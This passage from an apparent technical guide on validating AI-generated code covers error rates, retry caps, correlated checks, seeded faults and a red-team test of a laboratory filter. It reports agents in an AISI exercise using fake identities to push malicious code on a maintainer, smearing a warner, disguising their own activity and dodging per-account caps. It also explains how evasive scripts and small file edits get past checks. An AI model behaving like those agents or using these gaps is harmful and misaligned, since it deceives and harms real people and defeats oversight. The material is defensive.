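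The tool also relies on the agent to report which files it changed for each requirement. If the agent fails to report a file, a later check produces a warning, but only after the file has changed.

To detect changes after approval, the tool compares the words in an instruction file with those in the last version a person reviewed. Its similarity score is the number of distinct words the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If someone adds one new word to a file with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/101, or about 0.99. The tool treats any score of 0.80 or higher as low risk, so the added word would raise no alarm even if it reversed the meaning of a rule. Comparing digests would reveal the change. The tool already does this when it installs a file, and a gate should do it every time it relies on the file.

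An approval can also go out of date even if the code doesn't change. The laboratory's filter stores its approval of each script so that it needn't simulate identical code again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it by hand. Wang and colleagues chose this because re-simulating every script after each adjustment would take too long. They could instead store each approval with a digest of the limits for the devices the script uses. Changing a limit would then cancel only the approvals that depended on it.

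### Pressure on a maintainer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

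In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. SC Media reports that when someone warned the maintainer about the code, the agent used a separate fake account to discredit that person. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

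AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also warns against generalising from a few events under unusual test conditions. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day.

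A company is less exposed than an open-source project because it can ignore approvals from anyone who isn't an authorised employee, but invented supporters could still influence a real reviewer. Reviewers should rely on evidence they have obtained themselves, such as the result of running the code in an isolated environment, as one member of the public who became suspicious did in AISI's case. They should do the same when someone requests an emergency override.

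In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits, which may have contributed to the agent's misbehaviour. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. A protocol that no candidate can satisfy would put a generator in a similar position, so the team should confirm before generation starts that at least one candidate can pass legitimately.

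### What the error rates mean

Suppose a gate receives 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound ones.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The harmful share falls from 2% of submitted candidates to about 0.2% of admitted ones. But 49 of the 67 refusals, or 73%, are mistakes. Developers who see mostly mistaken refusals will start to assume the next one is mistaken too and press for an override.

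Better generators make this problem worse. If only 2 of the 1,000 candidates are harmful, the same gate refuses about 52, and fewer than 4% of those refusals are correct. The gate is as accurate as before, so the share of correct refusals alone is a poor measure of its quality. If 20 candidates are harmful and 95% of refusals must be correct, the gate can wrongly refuse only about one sound candidate in 1,000.

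The team can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose looser rules would cut false rejections to 1% but detect only 80% of harmful candidates. The gate would then wrongly refuse about 10 sound candidates instead of 49, and admit 4 harmful ones instead of 2. Because the looser rules prevent 39 false rejections but add two false admissions, the stricter gate is better if one harmful admission does more damage than about 20 false rejections. That is almost certainly true for code that handles customers' records, but may not be for a tool that formats internal reports.

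A real team doesn't know which admitted candidates are harmful, and looking for them is slow. If reviewers examined 100 of the 933 admitted candidates at random and judged each one correctly, they would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two harmful ones.

### Repeated attempts

The figures above are for one try per candidate, but the chance of a false admission grows with every resubmission. A harmful candidate with a 10% chance of passing each time has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

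With ten tries each, about 13 of the 20 harmful candidates would get in, instead of 2. The extra tries raise the admission rate for sound candidates much less, because nearly all of them pass by the second try.

| Tries allowed | Harmful candidates that get in | Sound candidates that never get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 27% | About 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost none |

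This is a good reason to set a low cap on tries and require a person to look at the case once the cap is reached. However, the table assumes that tries are independent, and real ones rarely are. For example, a sound candidate that breaks a badly written rule will fail every time it is submitted.

Madatha's tool stops automatic repairs after three rounds by default and calls in a person. Teams can set the cap anywhere from one to five. Madatha chose three partly because earlier research found that models' repairs become much less effective within two or three attempts. If a human reviewer rejects the work and sends it back a stage, the count for that stage resets to zero. The reset is reasonable when the reviewer has given new instructions, but it means the cap doesn't limit the total number of attempts.

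The count should also be kept for the task and the person responsible for it, not for the submitting account. In AISI's exercise, the agent that met resistance considered continuing under a new identity, and one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used. A per-account cap would not have limited the agents in either case.

Logging every refused version is as important as the cap, because when a candidate passes on its third try, a reviewer can compare it with the two that failed. A real repair removes the fault. If the only difference is that the validator no longer detects the suspicious part, the team has found both a bad candidate and a weakness in its gate.

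### Two checks with the same blind spots

A second check adds little protection when it misses mostly the same harmful candidates as the first, as can happen when two models read the same malicious instruction. If each check misses 10% of harmful candidates and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose that 8 of every 100 harmful candidates use a disguise that neither check can detect, and that each check also misses 2 of the other 92 at random. Each check still misses 10%, and both miss just over 8%.

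So about 1.6 harmful candidates out of the 1,000 get in with the second check, instead of 2 without it. If the checks were independent, only 0.2 would get in. If either check can refuse a candidate and their mistakes on sound code are independent, false rejections rise from 49 to about 96, which nearly doubles the work of handling them. The disguised candidates pass every time, so more tries don't change their result.

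Checks miss the same errors when they have a common source, for example when one model writes both a program and its tests. Copied rules are another possible source. Madatha studied agent instructions and build workflows in 10,008 public repositories and found that about 10% of the files were exact copies of a file in another repository, even after adjusting for *forks* (copies of whole projects). Two teams that review each other's code might therefore be unknowingly using the same instructions.

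Wang and colleagues' filter combines its checks more carefully. Its simulation can't follow paths that depend on a measurement, so a separate check scans the script's text for them. But a script can still hide the dependence from the text check and follow a harmless path in the simulation. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the filter's open gaps.

The fraud team would gain more from checks that fail for different reasons. For example, a bad candidate that passes a test of the scorer's answers still can't send data to an outside address if a firewall blocks the connection. To find out how independent two checks are, the team has to run both on the same bad candidates and count how many get past both.

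### Planting known faults

A *seeded violation* is a candidate that the team deliberately makes faulty and submits to the gate like any other. Because the team knows the gate should refuse it, the team can count how many seeded violations get through. The fraud team's thirteen faulty scorers, each of which breaks one clause of the protocol, are a good starting set. The team should add the scorer that approves everything, the hidden branch, and a few candidates whose evidence is missing, forged or out of date.

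The team can learn more by switching off one clause at a time and resubmitting the matching faulty scorer. If the scorer now passes, that clause was the one stopping it. If the gate still refuses the scorer, another check covers the same fault. If the scorer passed before the team switched the clause off, the clause isn't working.

Madatha's study ran the simplest kind of seeded violations through the matching checks: 10 altered files, 15 agents with forbidden permissions, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The tool caught all 45. Madatha stresses that these results carry "no information about field effectiveness", because they show only that handwritten detectors catch inputs built to trigger them. Such a test is still worth repeating after every change to a gate, since it would expose a check that someone had accidentally disconnected.

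Even a well-chosen set of seeds gives only a loose bound on the gate's miss rate if the set is small. By the same reasoning as for the 5,000 generated cases, a gate that catches all of 20 seeds could still have a miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 seeds without a miss. The seeds would also have to resemble the harmful code that the gate will receive in use, which nobody can guarantee. It helps if the person who writes the seeds hasn't worked on the validators, and the generator should never be given the seeds.

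*Mutation testing* automates the idea for a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". It runs the tests on every mutant, and the suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them, and someone has to leave them out of the count. The *mutation score* is the share of the remaining mutants that the suite detects. If the tool makes 200 mutants of the fraud scorer, of which 10 behave exactly like the original, and the tests detect 160 of the other 190, the score is 160/190, or 84%.

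Mutants that pass every test are often more useful than the mutation score. If a mutant declines payments from a risk score of 0.91 instead of 0.90 and every test passes, the team knows it needs a test with a risk score between those values. But the changes are small and resemble ordinary mistakes, so a high mutation score is no evidence that the tests would catch a deliberately hidden fault. Each mutant also needs its own run of the tests. At a minute per run, 200 mutants take more than three hours.

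Seeds also help the team interpret a change in the gate's record. If the gate starts refusing fewer candidates, the generator may have improved, or it may be hiding its faults better. METR raises the same problem about models, and says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer visible faults. If the gate still catches the usual share of seeds, the team can rule out a broken check, but not a new kind of fault that no seed represents.

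Seeds must be harmless even if they escape, because a gate that misses one will admit it. A seed for the network clause can try to contact an address the team controls and send only a marker. The team should also confirm for itself that the test environment is sealed, because Anthropic and its partner both mistakenly believed that theirs was.

### 1,932 scripts against a laboratory filter

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test of their filter. They had designed it for an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text, but here they assumed one that was trying to get past it. People and language models wrote 1,932 scripts, each with a predicted outcome, and the researchers added about 250 tests of the filter's internal parts.

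The filter blocked every script that openly exceeded a limit, whether in a single command or over many. Nobody managed to reuse an authorisation, transfer it to a different script, or forge or erase the log. The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts used for comparison. If future work resembles those scripts, the false-rejection rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

Some scripts written to evade the filter got through. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these approvals to deliberate choices about responsibility. For example, the filter doesn't limit devices that the operator never listed, and it can't correct a limit that the operator set wrongly. They class the rest as open gaps, caused by the check of the script's text, differences between the simulation and the real equipment, and the scanning tool, which can run unreviewed files. This is a fair way to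 decide who should fix what, but it makes the filter's record look better than it would to someone whose equipment was damaged. An operator measuring a gate should count every harmful approval as a false admission, whoever was responsible for preventing it.

Every evasive script that passed the filter used some indirect way of writing its commands, and none of the 631 ordinary scripts did. Wang and colleagues therefore propose replacing the filter's list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones, so that it refuses unfamiliar code by default. The laboratory can accept a stricter rule because the filter has produced no false rejections so far. How many the new rule causes will depend on how often the laboratory's agent has a good reason to write something new, which Wang and colleagues hope to learn from a long unattended run. The 1,932 scripts can't provide that figure, because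 most were written to probe the filter, not to run experiments.
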